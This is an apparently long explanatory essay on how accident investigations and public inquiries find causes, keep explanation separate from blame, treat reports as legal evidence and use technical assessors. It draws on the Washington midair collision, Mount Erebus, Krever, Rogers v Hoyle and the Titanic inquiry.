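The investigators ruled out several possible causes. Both crews were qualified and unlikely to have been tired, neither aircraft had a mechanical failure that contributed to the accident, and the weather was good enough to fly by sight. The tower was below its target staffing but had enough people that night.

The helicopter collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot maximum for that stretch of Route 4, but the NTSB concluded that the crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low and thought they were under the limit. The board tested three other Black Hawks from the same battalion and also found a discrepancy of about 100 feet in their altitude readings. Several small errors in an altimeter, each within its permitted tolerance, can add up to a large one. The crew did not mention a faulty altimeter on the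 cockpit recording.

Investigators then looked at 523 other helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 and found that 260 had gone above the maximum altitude at some point. Even a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet from a jet landing on runway 33. The inquiry had moved from one crew's flying to Army manuals and the design of the route.

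The next puzzle was why the helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that he could see the jet. No recording could show what he was looking at, so the NTSB inferred it from several pieces of evidence:

- He answered the first call almost immediately, although four or five aircraft would have appeared as a tight cluster of lights near the horizon.
- Investigators who looked at similar traffic through night vision goggles from a nearby roof struggled to tell which aircraft was closest.
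- He never pointed the jet out to the other pilot, though they had discussed other nearby traffic at length.
- Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals in the previous year had landed on runway 33, so he would have expected the jet to be heading for runway 1.
- Just before the collision he told the other pilot to come left, which would have taken them away from traffic for runway 1.

The board concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Radio problems made the mistake harder to correct. Interference obscured the controller's words about the jet circling to another runway, and someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction to "pass behind" the jet.

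In the tower, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. He told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" when he had ten aircraft on his frequency. Some minutes later, about 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12. Separate controllers would have had seven airplanes and five helicopters respectively. The NTSB found that the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory" if the tower had divided the work, which is a much weaker claim than the Australians' "probably".

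The helicopter's transponder was set up wrongly, so it was not broadcasting its position through a system called ADS-B. Applying the counterfactual test, the board found that this did not contribute to the accident. The tower was already tracking the helicopter by radar, and the jet had no equipment to receive the signal, so broadcasting would have changed nothing. The board still recommended that the Army inspect its transponders at least once a year.

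Finally, the board examined what the FAA could have known. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The FAA's own rules required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce records of any review.

NTSB board members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations at a public meeting in January 2026, according to the agency's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The final report lists 76 findings because it repeats two from an urgent report of March 2025. Some of the findings have nothing to do with the cause of the collision. In several of these, the board criticises the FAA for waiting until the following day to test the controllers for drugs and for not testing them for alcohol at all, although there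 was no evidence that any of them was under the influence of either.

The probable cause statement starts with the FAA, which put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not regularly review the route and did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also cites an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. Three more causes follow: the helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet by sight, the tower team was overloaded and had no process for assessing risk during a shift, and the Army did not make sure pilots knew about altimeter errors. The statement then lists five contributing factors, including the limits of the collision-warning systems on both aircraft, airline schedules that strained the tower, and poor sharing of safety data.

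It's hard to see what separates the causal matters from the contributing ones. The jet's warning system could not give its pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft at such a low height. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that gives these instructions at lower heights cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. That is stronger counterfactual evidence than the "might" about the tower, but the NTSB classed the tower's overload as causal and the limits of the warning systems as contributing. Under the Australian definition, both could have been classed as contributing factors if the evidence about the tower was strong enough.

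### Hindsight

Investigators know that the accident happened, and this affects their judgement of what people should have foreseen. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Groups told that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, also gave higher odds to the outcome they had heard. In a second experiment he asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the effect persisted.

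The best support for a finding that the FAA failed to act on an obvious risk is evidence from before the crash. On 24 May 2013, a controller at the same airport told a helicopter to "pass behind" a regional jet that was circling to the same runway. The jet had to abandon its landing to avoid a collision, as The Air Current reported. Together with the hundreds of close encounters and repeated concerns from air traffic staff, this shows that the warnings were real, but not how clearly they stood out from the other risks the FAA was dealing with. To judge that, one would want to know how many other airports had similar records and no collision.

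The psychologist James Reason and colleagues, whom the ATSB quotes, argue that hindsight is mainly a problem when people use it to hold individuals responsible, and that knowing how the last accident happened helps someone trying to prevent the next one. This argument is a good defence of recommendations, since a warning sign can be worth acting on even if nobody could have been expected to spot it. It is a weaker defence of findings that somebody "failed" to do something, because those imply that the person should have known better.

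### Finding what the model predicts

Investigators also use a theory of how accidents happen. The best known is James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) adapted it into five levels: the events, individual actions, local conditions such as fatigue, risk controls such as training and alarms, and the organisational influences behind those controls.

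In their 2009 paper *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied eight Swedish investigation manuals and found that the accident model behind a manual shapes what its users look for. CASA's lawyers made much the same point at the Lockhart River inquest, arguing that a model with a level for organisations encourages investigators to find fault with organisations, including CASA.

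The coroner did not think the model was biased, and the ATSB has a reasonable answer to the charge that it is. It uses the model only to suggest possible factors, which investigators then test against the evidence. Most of its investigations find no problem at the organisational level, often because the evidence is lacking or nobody could practicably have done anything. But while testing can rule out bad suggestions, it can't supply a factor that nobody thought to look for, which is the more worrying half of what Lundberg and colleagues found. A 2007 analysis of US commercial aviation accidents, which the ATSB cites, found that a small proportion of the factors in investigation reports concerned risk controls or organisations. American airlines probably did not have fewer organisational problems than Australian ones, so the method of investigation may explain a good part of the difference.

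The opposite worry is that investigators now focus too much on organisations and too little on the crew. Reason himself suspected in 1997 that the pendulum "may have swung too far". Critics of the Bangkok investigation argued that the ATSB had paid too little attention to the captain's last-minute decision to cancel a go-around (an aborted landing), which they considered the critical event. The ATSB answered that it had examined the decision in detail but had no evidence to explain it, whereas it could trace the crew's other four mistakes to training and procedures that the airline could improve.

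### The case against a root cause

A *root cause* is supposed to be the deepest cause of an accident, the one to fix to prevent a recurrence. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on incident analysis, distinguishes root causes, which threaten future safety, from causal factors, which belong to a single incident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks searching for a root cause does harm. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that investigators stop at a largely arbitrary point and tend to settle on an event that is familiar, that they know how to fix or that is politically acceptable. The organisation then fixes that one thing, leaves the conditions that produced it, and has another accident that looks different only on the surface. She wants investigators to examine why the controls at every level, from the operator to the regulator, failed to keep the system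 safe.

Investigators have already accepted much of this. The NTSB's statement on Washington names more than one cause. The ATSB refuses to say which contributing factors mattered most, because companies with money or reputations at stake will argue that the most important factor was somebody else's fault. In the RAND study, people involved in air crash litigation said that an NTSB probable cause serves as a "roadmap to liability", which gives some support to the ATSB's concern.

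Somebody still has to decide what to fix first, especially when there are 50 recommendations. The ATSB ranks problems by the danger they pose to future operations, whether or not they contributed to the accident. According to a database of inquiry recommendations from the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the ATSB stop "forecasting the probability of future events" and concentrate on what had allowed the accident under investigation to happen. The committee had a point, since a forecast is usually less certain than a finding about something that has already happened. But an investigator who followed its advice strictly would have had little reason to mention the ungrooved runway at Bangkok.

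## What a finding does when it binds nobody

An inquiry's published conclusions about what caused an accident usually bind nobody. No company owes damages because of a report, and no court has to agree with it. People still dispute reports for years, because a report can ruin a career, show a claimant whom to sue or lead a legislature to change the law.

### Findings, criticism, liability and recommendations

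The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Attorney General) v. Canada (Commission of Inquiry on the Blood System)* (1997) includes a useful example, an imaginary Company X that makes clotting products for patients. Four different kinds of statement are possible about it:

- A *finding of fact* is a conclusion about what happened. By the autumn of 1984, Company X knew that its process did not destroy the agent that causes AIDS. A safer process was available, and the company did not withdraw its products.
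- A *criticism of conduct* measures those facts against a standard. Company X behaved unacceptably.
- A *ruling on liability* applies the law. Company X was negligent and must compensate its patients.
- A *recommendation* asks somebody to act. The regulator should order such products off the market as soon as a safer one exists.

The judges supplied the finding and the criticism. The ruling and the recommendation are examples of what a court and an inquiry might add.

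In Britain, section 2 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* bars a public inquiry from ruling on liability but protects its findings of fact, even when a lawyer could easily infer liability from them. Without this protection, companies could object to almost every important finding, since a fact that explains an accident well usually helps a claimant too. The panel would then be safest reporting only facts that didn't help explain the accident. Section 2 protects recommendations in the same way, as the wording in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Explanatory notes* shows. They need protection because advice to install an alarm suggests that there should have been one already.

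### The Krever inquiry

In the early 1980s, contaminated blood and blood products infected more than 1,000 Canadians with HIV and about 12,000 with hepatitis C. Justice Horace Krever led a federal inquiry. On the last scheduled day of hearings, his commission sent confidential notices to people and organisations it might accuse of misconduct. The Canadian Red Cross, the drug companies Bayer and Baxter, and some individuals went to court. They accepted that Krever could find facts, but argued that he could not judge their conduct in terms the public would take as a ruling on liability.

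The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this. The judges reasoned that if a commissioner could not report facts that made people look bad, the report would list changes without explaining why they were needed. On criticism, they used the example of Company X. They doubted that the words "unacceptable conduct" would make the public think any worse of the company, because the facts alone had already damaged its reputation.

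The court did say that a commissioner should criticise people only where the inquiry's task requires it, and should avoid the wording of criminal offences and the terms courts use to express civil liability. A commissioner can find that someone fell short of a standard, provided it is clear that the standard is not legally binding. Words such as "failure" and "responsible" are acceptable, and a commissioner need not resort to "linguistic contortions" to avoid every phrase that sounds legal.

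An inquiry's purpose matters as well as the words it uses. In an earlier case about the deaths of babies at a Toronto hospital, an Ontario court had barred a commissioner from naming anyone he thought responsible. One prosecution had already failed, the police were still investigating, and the government had described the deaths as apparently deliberate crimes, so naming a person would have amounted to calling them a murderer without a trial. The Supreme Court accepted that result but refused to apply such a strict rule to a broad inquiry like Krever's.

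Under these rules, a commissioner can write that a company failed to protect patients, but should not write that it was negligent. Many readers will see no difference. The better justification for the distinction is that an inquiry can hear evidence that a trial would exclude and doesn't offer a trial's safeguards, so it shouldn't use words suggesting that a court has tested the case. The judges suggested that commissioners explain this in a preface.

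### Reports as evidence in a lawsuit

A claimant will want to use a helpful accident report as evidence. Countries differ on whether a court may admit it, and even within one country the rules can differ between ship and aeroplane accidents.

| Report | Can a claimant use it as evidence in a damages case? |
|---|---|
| NTSB board report, including the probable cause | No, under 49 USC 1154(b) |
| NTSB factual report | Yes |
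| Scottish sheriff's determination after a fatal accident inquiry | No, under the 2016 Act |
| UK marine accident report | Only with a court's permission, for parts that rely on an inspector's legal powers |
| UK air accident report | Yes, in England and Wales |

Under the American rule, an investigation produces a factual report, which contains what the investigators found, and a separate board report, which contains the board's conclusions. According to the NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees*, Congress wanted to keep the board free of "entanglement" in lawsuits and to stop it having too much influence on them. For the same reasons, its staff can testify only about facts, and only in depositions or written answers, so anyone who wants an expert opinion has to hire somebody else.

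The division isn't perfectly clean. The same regulations acknowledge that a factual report may contain conclusions about which its writer cannot testify.

English judges took the opposite course in a case about a biplane crash. On 15 May 2011, Scott Hoyle took Orlando Rogers for a pleasure flight over Dorset in a 1940 Tiger Moth, which crashed, killing Rogers and seriously injuring Hoyle. Rogers's family sued, alleging that Hoyle had attempted a loop too close to the ground without enough training. Hoyle denied attempting a loop and said the rudder pedals had jammed.

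The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had published a report that supported the family. Witnesses told its inspectors they saw the plane begin a loop, and one watched it reach the top before it went into a spin. When the inspectors asked Hoyle how to recover from a spin in a Tiger Moth, he left out several crucial steps. Hoyle asked the court to exclude the report.

In the High Court's *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt refused to exclude the AAIB's report. He thought any rational person trying to find out why the plane crashed would want to know what the AAIB concluded. The witnesses' statements were fresh, whereas testimony at a trial might come years later. Courts had developed many of the old rules for excluding evidence because they feared juries would give it too much weight, and he saw less need for those rules when judges could be trusted to weigh evidence sensibly.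 He also found the report's facts and opinions hard to separate. When inspectors work out from marks on the ground that a plane was rotating to the right, they are both describing the marks and interpreting them.

Hoyle appealed, with support from the Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. They warned that people might be less open with investigators if the report could be used as evidence against them. The Court of Appeal ruled against them in March 2014, as the law firm HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) explains. The judges noted that claimants often can't get the information investigators have or afford their own experts. Lawyers had already been using AAIB reports to build cases, without any apparent harm to the AAIB's work. The trial judge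 could give a report little weight if its authors were anonymous or its evidence was secondhand, and nothing in it would be conclusive.

The argument from experience is weaker than it looks, because witnesses who kept cooperating when a report might help a claimant prepare a case might not do so once they knew that a judge would read it as evidence. The argument about money is stronger, because an airline can pay for its own reconstruction of a crash and a passenger's mother probably can't.

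The ruling also treats AAIB reports differently from the findings of judicial inquiries. Under an English rule from *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), one court's findings are not evidence of the facts in a later civil case. Hoyle's lawyer cited cases in which judges had likewise excluded the findings of a coroner, a wreck inquiry and an official inquiry into the collapse of the bank BCCI. The Court of Appeal held that the rule did not cover the AAIB, because its inspectors are experts giving opinions rather than judges deciding a dispute. A court may therefore consider the conclusions of engineers who held no public hearing, but not those of a judge who heard witnesses for months. This is odd, but it makes some sense, since the trial judge needs help with aerodynamics but can decide which witness to believe without another judge's advice.

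The marine rules give more weight to future investigations. In 2019 the Commercial Court refused to let the parties to a shipping arbitration use a report by the Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The judge was concerned about the effect on later investigations and on relations with other countries, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Marine Accident Investigation Branch safety report not admissible into arbitration* (2019). HFW noted after the Tiger Moth case that Parliament could apply the same rule to aircraft. Separate rules protect witness statements and cockpit recordings, even when the published report is admissible.

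### Challenging a report

Georgina Joshi, the pilot, died in the 2006 Indiana crash, which the NTSB attributed to her actions as she approached the runway. Her father, Yatish Joshi, hired an engineering firm, which studied radar data, air traffic recordings and witness statements and concluded that another plane had probably got in her way. He had also sued the government over the Federal Aviation Administration's part in the crash. The government settled and gave him a letter accepting that a court could find that negligent air traffic control was a cause. The NTSB decided that the firm's methods were flawed and did not change its own conclusion.

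In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the NTSB reports Joshi challenged. Joshi said the reports had harmed his reputation and finances and caused him distress. The court replied that, even if so, these were practical consequences rather than legal ones. It reasoned in part that nobody can use an NTSB report in a damages case, so the report does not determine anybody's rights. The rule that protects people from having a report used against them in court therefore also helps prevent them from getting a court to correct it.

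The judges went too far in one respect. They said this also applied to the factual report, but the NTSB's own regulations allow factual reports as evidence. Another federal appeals court nonetheless adopted the same reasoning in a later opinion, published by Justia.

A country can keep a report out of other cases and still let a court review it. Scotland does both, so the family doctor Karen Duncan could ask judges to strike out a sheriff's finding about her. Canadian judges have also reviewed findings that had no legal consequences. In *Morneault v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2000), the Federal Court of Appeal looked for some evidence behind each disputed finding and concluded that there was enough. This review was limited, because the judges did not hold the inquiry again, but it was still more than Joshi could get.

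### Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight to Antarctica flew into the side of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people aboard. New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, reported in 1980 that the probable cause was the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area of poor visibility when the crew was not certain of its position.

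The government also set up a royal commission, a form of public inquiry, under Justice Peter Mahon. His 1981 report blamed the airline. At their briefing, the pilots had seen a route down McMurdo Sound, over flat ice west of Mount Erebus. Hours before the flight, airline staff changed the coordinates of the route's last point in the computer flight plan, so that the track ran over the mountain instead, and nobody told the crew.

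A whiteout then hid the mistake from the crew. In a whiteout, snow and cloud merge and slopes become invisible, so a crew can believe it is looking across miles of level ground. According to the law firm network Lawlink (2020), even a rise as steep as Erebus can disappear.

The causes given in both reports could pass the counterfactual test. The plane would not have crashed if the captain had stayed high, and it probably would not have crashed if the route had still run down the sound. Chippindale and Mahon disagreed mainly about which of these facts needed explaining. Mahon asked why an experienced captain would fly low towards a mountain, and the changed coordinates were central to his answer because the captain thought the mountain was somewhere else.

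Mahon also decided that airline executives had followed a plan to conceal what had happened, and he called their evidence "an orchestrated litany of lies" (paragraph 377). He ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the cost of the commission. The airline, its chief executive Morrie Davis and another executive, Ian Gemmell, challenged these conclusions in court. They did not challenge his explanation of the crash, and erebus.co.nz's *Court of Appeal Judgement* stresses that the judges could not have reconsidered it.

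New Zealand's Court of Appeal cancelled the costs order. Mahon believed the ruling had destroyed his credibility, and he resigned as a judge. He appealed to the Privy Council in London, which was then New Zealand's highest court, and lost on 20 October 1983. Lawyers often date the case to 1984, when the law report was published.

The Privy Council's *Mahon v Air New Zealand Ltd* (1983) imposed two duties on anyone who makes findings in an investigation of this kind:

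1. They must base a finding on evidence that has some value as proof, and their reasoning must not contradict itself.
2. They must listen fairly to evidence and arguments against the finding from people it could harm, including people who would have responded if they had known of the risk.

The evidence for a conspiracy failed the first test. The judges accepted that Air New Zealand had made "inexcusable blunders" and that Mahon was entitled to find some of the evidence false. They thought executive pilots were untruthful when they denied specific knowledge of earlier Antarctic flights below 6,000 feet. But people can blunder, and even lie separately to protect themselves, without a common plan. erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement*, written from a pilot's point of view, calls the judges' treatment of one disputed map "curious".

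The second problem was that the executives had no proper chance to answer the charge of conspiracy before Mahon published it. The judges blamed much of this on time pressure. During 75 days of hearings, the commission had stopped requiring written statements in advance and changed the agreed order of witnesses, and the lawyers had made no opening statements.

Mahon rejected the idea that he should have warned anyone. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, he said most lawyers had never heard that "you had to warn witnesses that you might not believe them". He would have had a good point at a trial, where judges don't warn witnesses because the accusation is already in the written claim and the other side's lawyer puts it to them in cross-examination. An inquiry has no written claim, so people may learn of an accusation only when they read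 the report. Mahon had also accused a group of executives of organised perjury, which is much more serious than disbelieving a witness.

### Warning letters and delay

A warning letter meets the second Erebus duty by telling people what an inquiry may say about them while there is still time to change it. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, a British public inquiry's report cannot include explicit or significant criticism of a person unless the chair has sent them a warning letter and given them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The letter must state the criticism, the facts behind it and the supporting evidence. Listing those facts also helps with the duty to have evidence, because the chair may notice that there aren't enough.

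Air accident inspectors did something similar under the regulations in force at the time of the Tiger Moth crash. If their report might damage someone's reputation, they gave that person notice of the relevant analysis and conclusions and 28 days to comment, as the Court of Appeal's *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014) describes.

An inquiry that sends letters early may not yet know what it will conclude, but one that waits gives people only a few weeks to answer years of evidence. The recipients of Krever's notices complained that he had waited until the end of the hearings to send them, but the Supreme Court thought he could not have given enough detail sooner. It wanted such notices to be as detailed as possible, and saw little risk to reputations as long as the notices stayed confidential.

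Baxter also complained that it had not been a formal participant in the inquiry. The court was unsympathetic and said the company must have known that its conduct would come under scrutiny, and had taken a "calculated risk" by not applying to take part.

The recipients could challenge the notices before there was a report. The first court began hearing the case in May 1996, the Supreme Court ruled 16 months later, and Parliament received Krever's final report two months after that, on 26 November 1997. The inquiry may have continued drafting during the litigation, so the notices did not necessarily delay it by the full 16 months. The Supreme Court tried to discourage similar early challenges by holding that people should normally wait for the report before suing.

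Even without litigation, a large inquiry may have to send letters to dozens of people, consider their replies and rewrite whole chapters. If one manager shows that a colleague made the decision, the colleague will need a letter too. A technical investigation that criticises two companies can complete this process much faster. The delay seems worth it for serious accusations, as Mahon's experience suggests, but an inquiry can avoid some of it by leaving out criticism that isn't needed to explain what happened.

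### Recommendations and the 2026 dispute in Congress

Recommendations do not bind anyone either, but some people have to answer them. American law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to respond in writing to each recommendation the NTSB sends. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal. In Scotland, a participant in a fatal accident inquiry has eight weeks to respond to a sheriff's recommendation. The *Inquiries Act 2005* does not require the government to respond to the recommendations of a British public inquiry.

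The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt around 80% of its recommendations. The industry had carried out most of the 20 recommendations from after the Carmont derailment by the time the sheriff reported. These are good results, but a new line in a manual and a multibillion-dollar change to aircraft carry the same weight in a count. The most important recommendation after the Washington midair collision shows how long an expensive change can be delayed.

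Aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B. In busy airspace, they generally have to carry the transmitter, ADS-B Out, but not the receiver, ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB has recommended requiring the receiver since 2008, but the FAA has not done so (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026). In NTSB simulations, a system using ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026).

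In December 2025, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The bill fell one vote short in the House of Representatives in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. House leaders had just introduced a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which they said addressed all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations.

The NTSB (2026) disagreed, telling House committee leaders in a letter of 26 February that the bill addressed "a few" recommendations but fell short on many others, and that the board could not support it. The bill asked the FAA to draft a rule on the best locator technology, with exemptions for business jets and small planes in some airspace, rather than requiring ADS-B In directly. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, also thought the bill too weak in limiting when military aircraft could switch off their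 transmitters. She objected most strongly to politicians using the NTSB's name. According to the Associated Press story carried by WTOP (2026), she said they could disagree about policy "all day" but were wrong to present the bill as the board's recommendations. The committee's leaders had defended the bill and promised to work with the families and the Senate, but declined to respond to her criticism.

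The House passed its own version of the ALERT Act in April, and negotiations continued through the summer. On 17 November, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that have to carry ADS-B Out (AVweb, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). In early December, lawmakers had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass a final version by the end of the year (Fox 5 DC, *Flight 5342 families urge Congress to pass aviation safety reforms*, 2026).

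Some changes did not need a new law. The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around the airport after the crash. The Army had planned to resume training flights there in December 2026, but postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving such decisions to politicians, because the NTSB is responsible for safety, while Congress also has to consider what equipment costs small operators and when military aircraft need to hide their positions. Still, 18 years is a long time to spend on a decision about a receiver. The NTSB could at least keep arguing for it during that time, whereas the chair of a British public inquiry normally has no role after the inquiry reports.

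### Whether explanation and blame can be kept apart

The best argument for separating explanation from blame is that they require different evidence. The Washington investigators could test altimeters to explain why the helicopter was too high, without deciding whether its pilots had been careless. The sheriff in Duncan's case could list a referral as a precaution while accepting that a reasonable doctor might not have made one. Blaming someone also requires deciding what that person could fairly have been expected to do, and an inquiry can often prevent the next accident without settling that.

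The separation is much harder to maintain when the explanation is a decision by somebody who knew the danger. Even a neutral account of Company X damages its reputation, because the important fact is that the company knew its product could infect patients and kept supplying it. An inquiry that omitted this knowledge would not explain why the infections continued. The UK's marine regulations partly allow for this. According to Hill Dickinson's *Ocean Prefect Shipping Ltd -v- Dampskibsselskabet Norden AS [2019] EWHC 3368 (Comm)*, an investigation's purpose is not to apportion blame "except so far as is necessary" to prevent future accidents.

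Erebus also shows that two investigators can agree on most of the facts and still blame different people by starting the explanation at different points. Readers, too, will assign blame where a finding does not. In *Joshi*, three federal judges wrote that, in the board's judgment, "the probable fault remained with the pilot", although the statutory term is "probable cause". On the next page, they explained that NTSB investigations are not meant to determine liability.

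The law has reasonable control over what people do with a report. It can keep the report out of a trial, require a warning before criticism and leave punishment to somebody else. It has much less control over what readers conclude. When the Privy Council held that Mahon himself had breached a rule of natural justice, its judges insisted that such a breach carried no moral overtones and that their ruling should not harm his reputation, but he had already resigned.

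## Technical assessors

An assessor is a specialist who sits with the person leading an inquiry and advises on technical matters, but doesn't give evidence or make the decision. Judges chaired 44 of Britain's 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, according to Institute for Government figures that Browning cites. Few judges know how fire spreads through a wall or how fast a ship can safely steam near ice.

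Section 11 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* lets a minister appoint assessors before an inquiry starts, after consulting the chair, and lets the chair appoint them later. It requires only that they have relevant expertise. According to the Act's explanatory notes, assessors have none of the panel's powers and no responsibility for its findings. They can stay for the whole inquiry or help with one subject. The notes give the example of Lord Laming's inquiry, held before the Act, into the killing of a child, Victoria Climbié. He had four assessors, including a consultant paediatrician and a detective superintendent.

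An inquiry can use specialists in other ways too:

| Role | Job | Answers questions at a hearing? | Shares the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Gathers and analyses evidence | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Expert witness | Gives an opinion as evidence | Yes | No |
| Assessor | Advises the person in charge | No | Not in a British public inquiry |
| Panel member | Weighs the evidence and agrees the report with the chair | No | Yes |

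The same engineer could often do any of these jobs, so whoever appoints the engineer also decides how openly others can test the advice. Dr Judith Smith, a health policy specialist, did two of them at the Mid Staffordshire inquiry into failures at an NHS trust. She testified over two days as an expert witness, then became an assessor almost two years later, when the inquiry was writing its report. A House of Lords committee thought this had worked well enough, but doubted that one person should usually give evidence in public and then advise the chair in private on the same issues. The chair might, for instance, want advice on how far to trust the assessor's own testimony.

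### Nautical assessors

Courts have long used technical assessors in shipping cases. When two ships collide and their owners sue, each side brings its own experts to the Admiralty Court in London. The judge often also consults independent assessors, who are mariners known as the "Elder Brethren" of Trinity House, a maritime corporation. As Steamship Mutual's *Collision Court Consultation With Nautical Assessors* (2005) explains, the judge hears both sides and then asks the assessors about the case itself or a hypothetical one. The judge can reject their answers, a rule that goes back at least to *The Ansonia* in 1920.

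Assessors can also disagree with each other. *The Llanelly* (1925), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, concerned a collision between a steam barge and a steamer in a Liverpool dock after the gates suddenly opened. The Court of Appeal had its own two assessors, whose advice was "diametrically opposite" to that of the trial assessors, and it allowed the appeal. Without an appeal, the trial assessors' advice on seamanship would have stood.

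Assessors had a larger role in formal investigations of shipping casualties. Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1894, each assessor had to either sign the report or send written reasons for dissenting to the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of shipping. *The Merchant Shipping (Formal Investigations) Rules 1985* kept this requirement and let assessors sign with reservations. The wreck commissioner, who led the investigation, had to report the assessors' findings as well as his own.

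If an officer might lose his certificate, the 1985 rules required at least two assessors. Wherever possible, one of them had to have done the same job on the same type of ship. A merchant captain on the official list of assessors needed at least two years in command and could not be over 70. These assessors were judging members of their own profession and came much closer to making decisions than assessors under section 11 do. In *The Seistan* (1959), also in Lloyd's Law Reports, a court reheard a case to decide whether an assessor had been justified in censuring a chief engineer after a ship sank.

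An assessor's duty to sign the report or dissent stops a commissioner from claiming the support of a specialist who disagrees. The duty is less useful to the people the report criticises, because under the 1985 rules a dissent went to the Secretary of State and the parties had no express right to a copy.

### The Titanic inquiry

The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912 with the loss of about 1,500 lives. Eight days later the Lord Chancellor appointed a wreck commissioner, Lord Mersey, and the Home Secretary nominated five assessors on 26 April. The Titanic Inquiry Project's *British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry* lists them:

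- Professor J. Harvard Biles, who held the chair of naval architecture at Glasgow
- Rear Admiral S. A. Gough-Calthorpe of the Royal Navy
- Commander F. C. A. Lyon
- Captain A. W. Clarke of Trinity House
- Edward Chaston, the senior engineer assessor

The Board of Trade gave the court 26 questions. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Annex to the Report* (1912), the court examined 97 witnesses over 37 public sittings to answer them. The court could answer some questions, such as how many people each lifeboat carried, from witnesses and records alone, but others required professional judgement. Question 12 was whether the ship's precautions against ice were those that vessels usually took. Question 14 was how fast the ship was going and whether that speed was excessive in the circumstances. A lawyer could work out the speed from the evidence, but would need a mariner's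 help to judge whether it was excessive.

The Board of Trade's questions also covered its own conduct, since it made the rules on lifeboats. An American senator had already blamed the Board's "laxity of regulation and hasty inspection" for the disaster, as Daugherty recounts for History.com. In Question 26, the Board did at least invite the court to report on those rules and suggest changes.

Mersey signed the report on 30 July 1912. Below his signature, all five assessors signed the statement "We concur in the above report" (British government, *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'*, 1912). Their signatures show that none of them dissented, but a reader can't tell whether Biles settled a question about the ship's construction, whether the two naval officers disagreed about the speed, or whether Mersey changed his mind after talking to any of them.

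The government paid four of the assessors £70 to £78 each, on its usual scale of fees. The fifth received £500, including expenses. A minister told the House of Commons that this was because the assessor's case stood "upon a different footing", but did not name him or explain further (Hansard, 1912).

### Grenfell and New Zealand

Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired appeal judge, appointed three assessors to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. The biographies published by the inquiry show that he interpreted technical advice broadly. Joe Montgomery, who had run large housing and regeneration programmes, advised on social housing and on how the inquiry should involve residents. Joyce Redfearn, a council chief executive for 17 years, advised on how local authorities managed money, bought building services and responded to the fire. David Nethercot, an emeritus professor of civil engineering at Imperial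 College London, advised on the design and refurbishment of the building.

The inquiry's protocol expected assessors to read documents and experts' reports and to attend hearings on their subjects. They could suggest questions to counsel before a witness appeared, but were not expected to ask any themselves, and nobody could cross-examine them. According to Construction Management, the inquiry also appointed 12 expert witnesses for its first phase, including the fire engineer Barbara Lane, to write reports and testify about them. A company that disagreed with Lane could answer her report and propose questions for her, but it could do neither with the assessor Nethercot.

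New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) is a standing body that investigates air, rail and marine accidents. Its commissioners decide what caused an accident after hearing from its professional investigators. In 2026 the four commissioners were two lawyers, a former fighter pilot and a former head of road policing, according to TAIC's *Commissioners*. With these backgrounds, they need advice on technical subjects such as railway signalling.

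The *Transport Accident Investigation Commission Act 1990* has let New Zealand's commission appoint "any suitably qualified person" as an assessor since 1993. The commission can also co-opt an assessor as a member, who may then speak at its meetings but can vote only if the commission resolves to allow it. A New Zealand assessor can therefore become a decision-maker partway through an inquiry, which a British assessor can't do without joining the panel.

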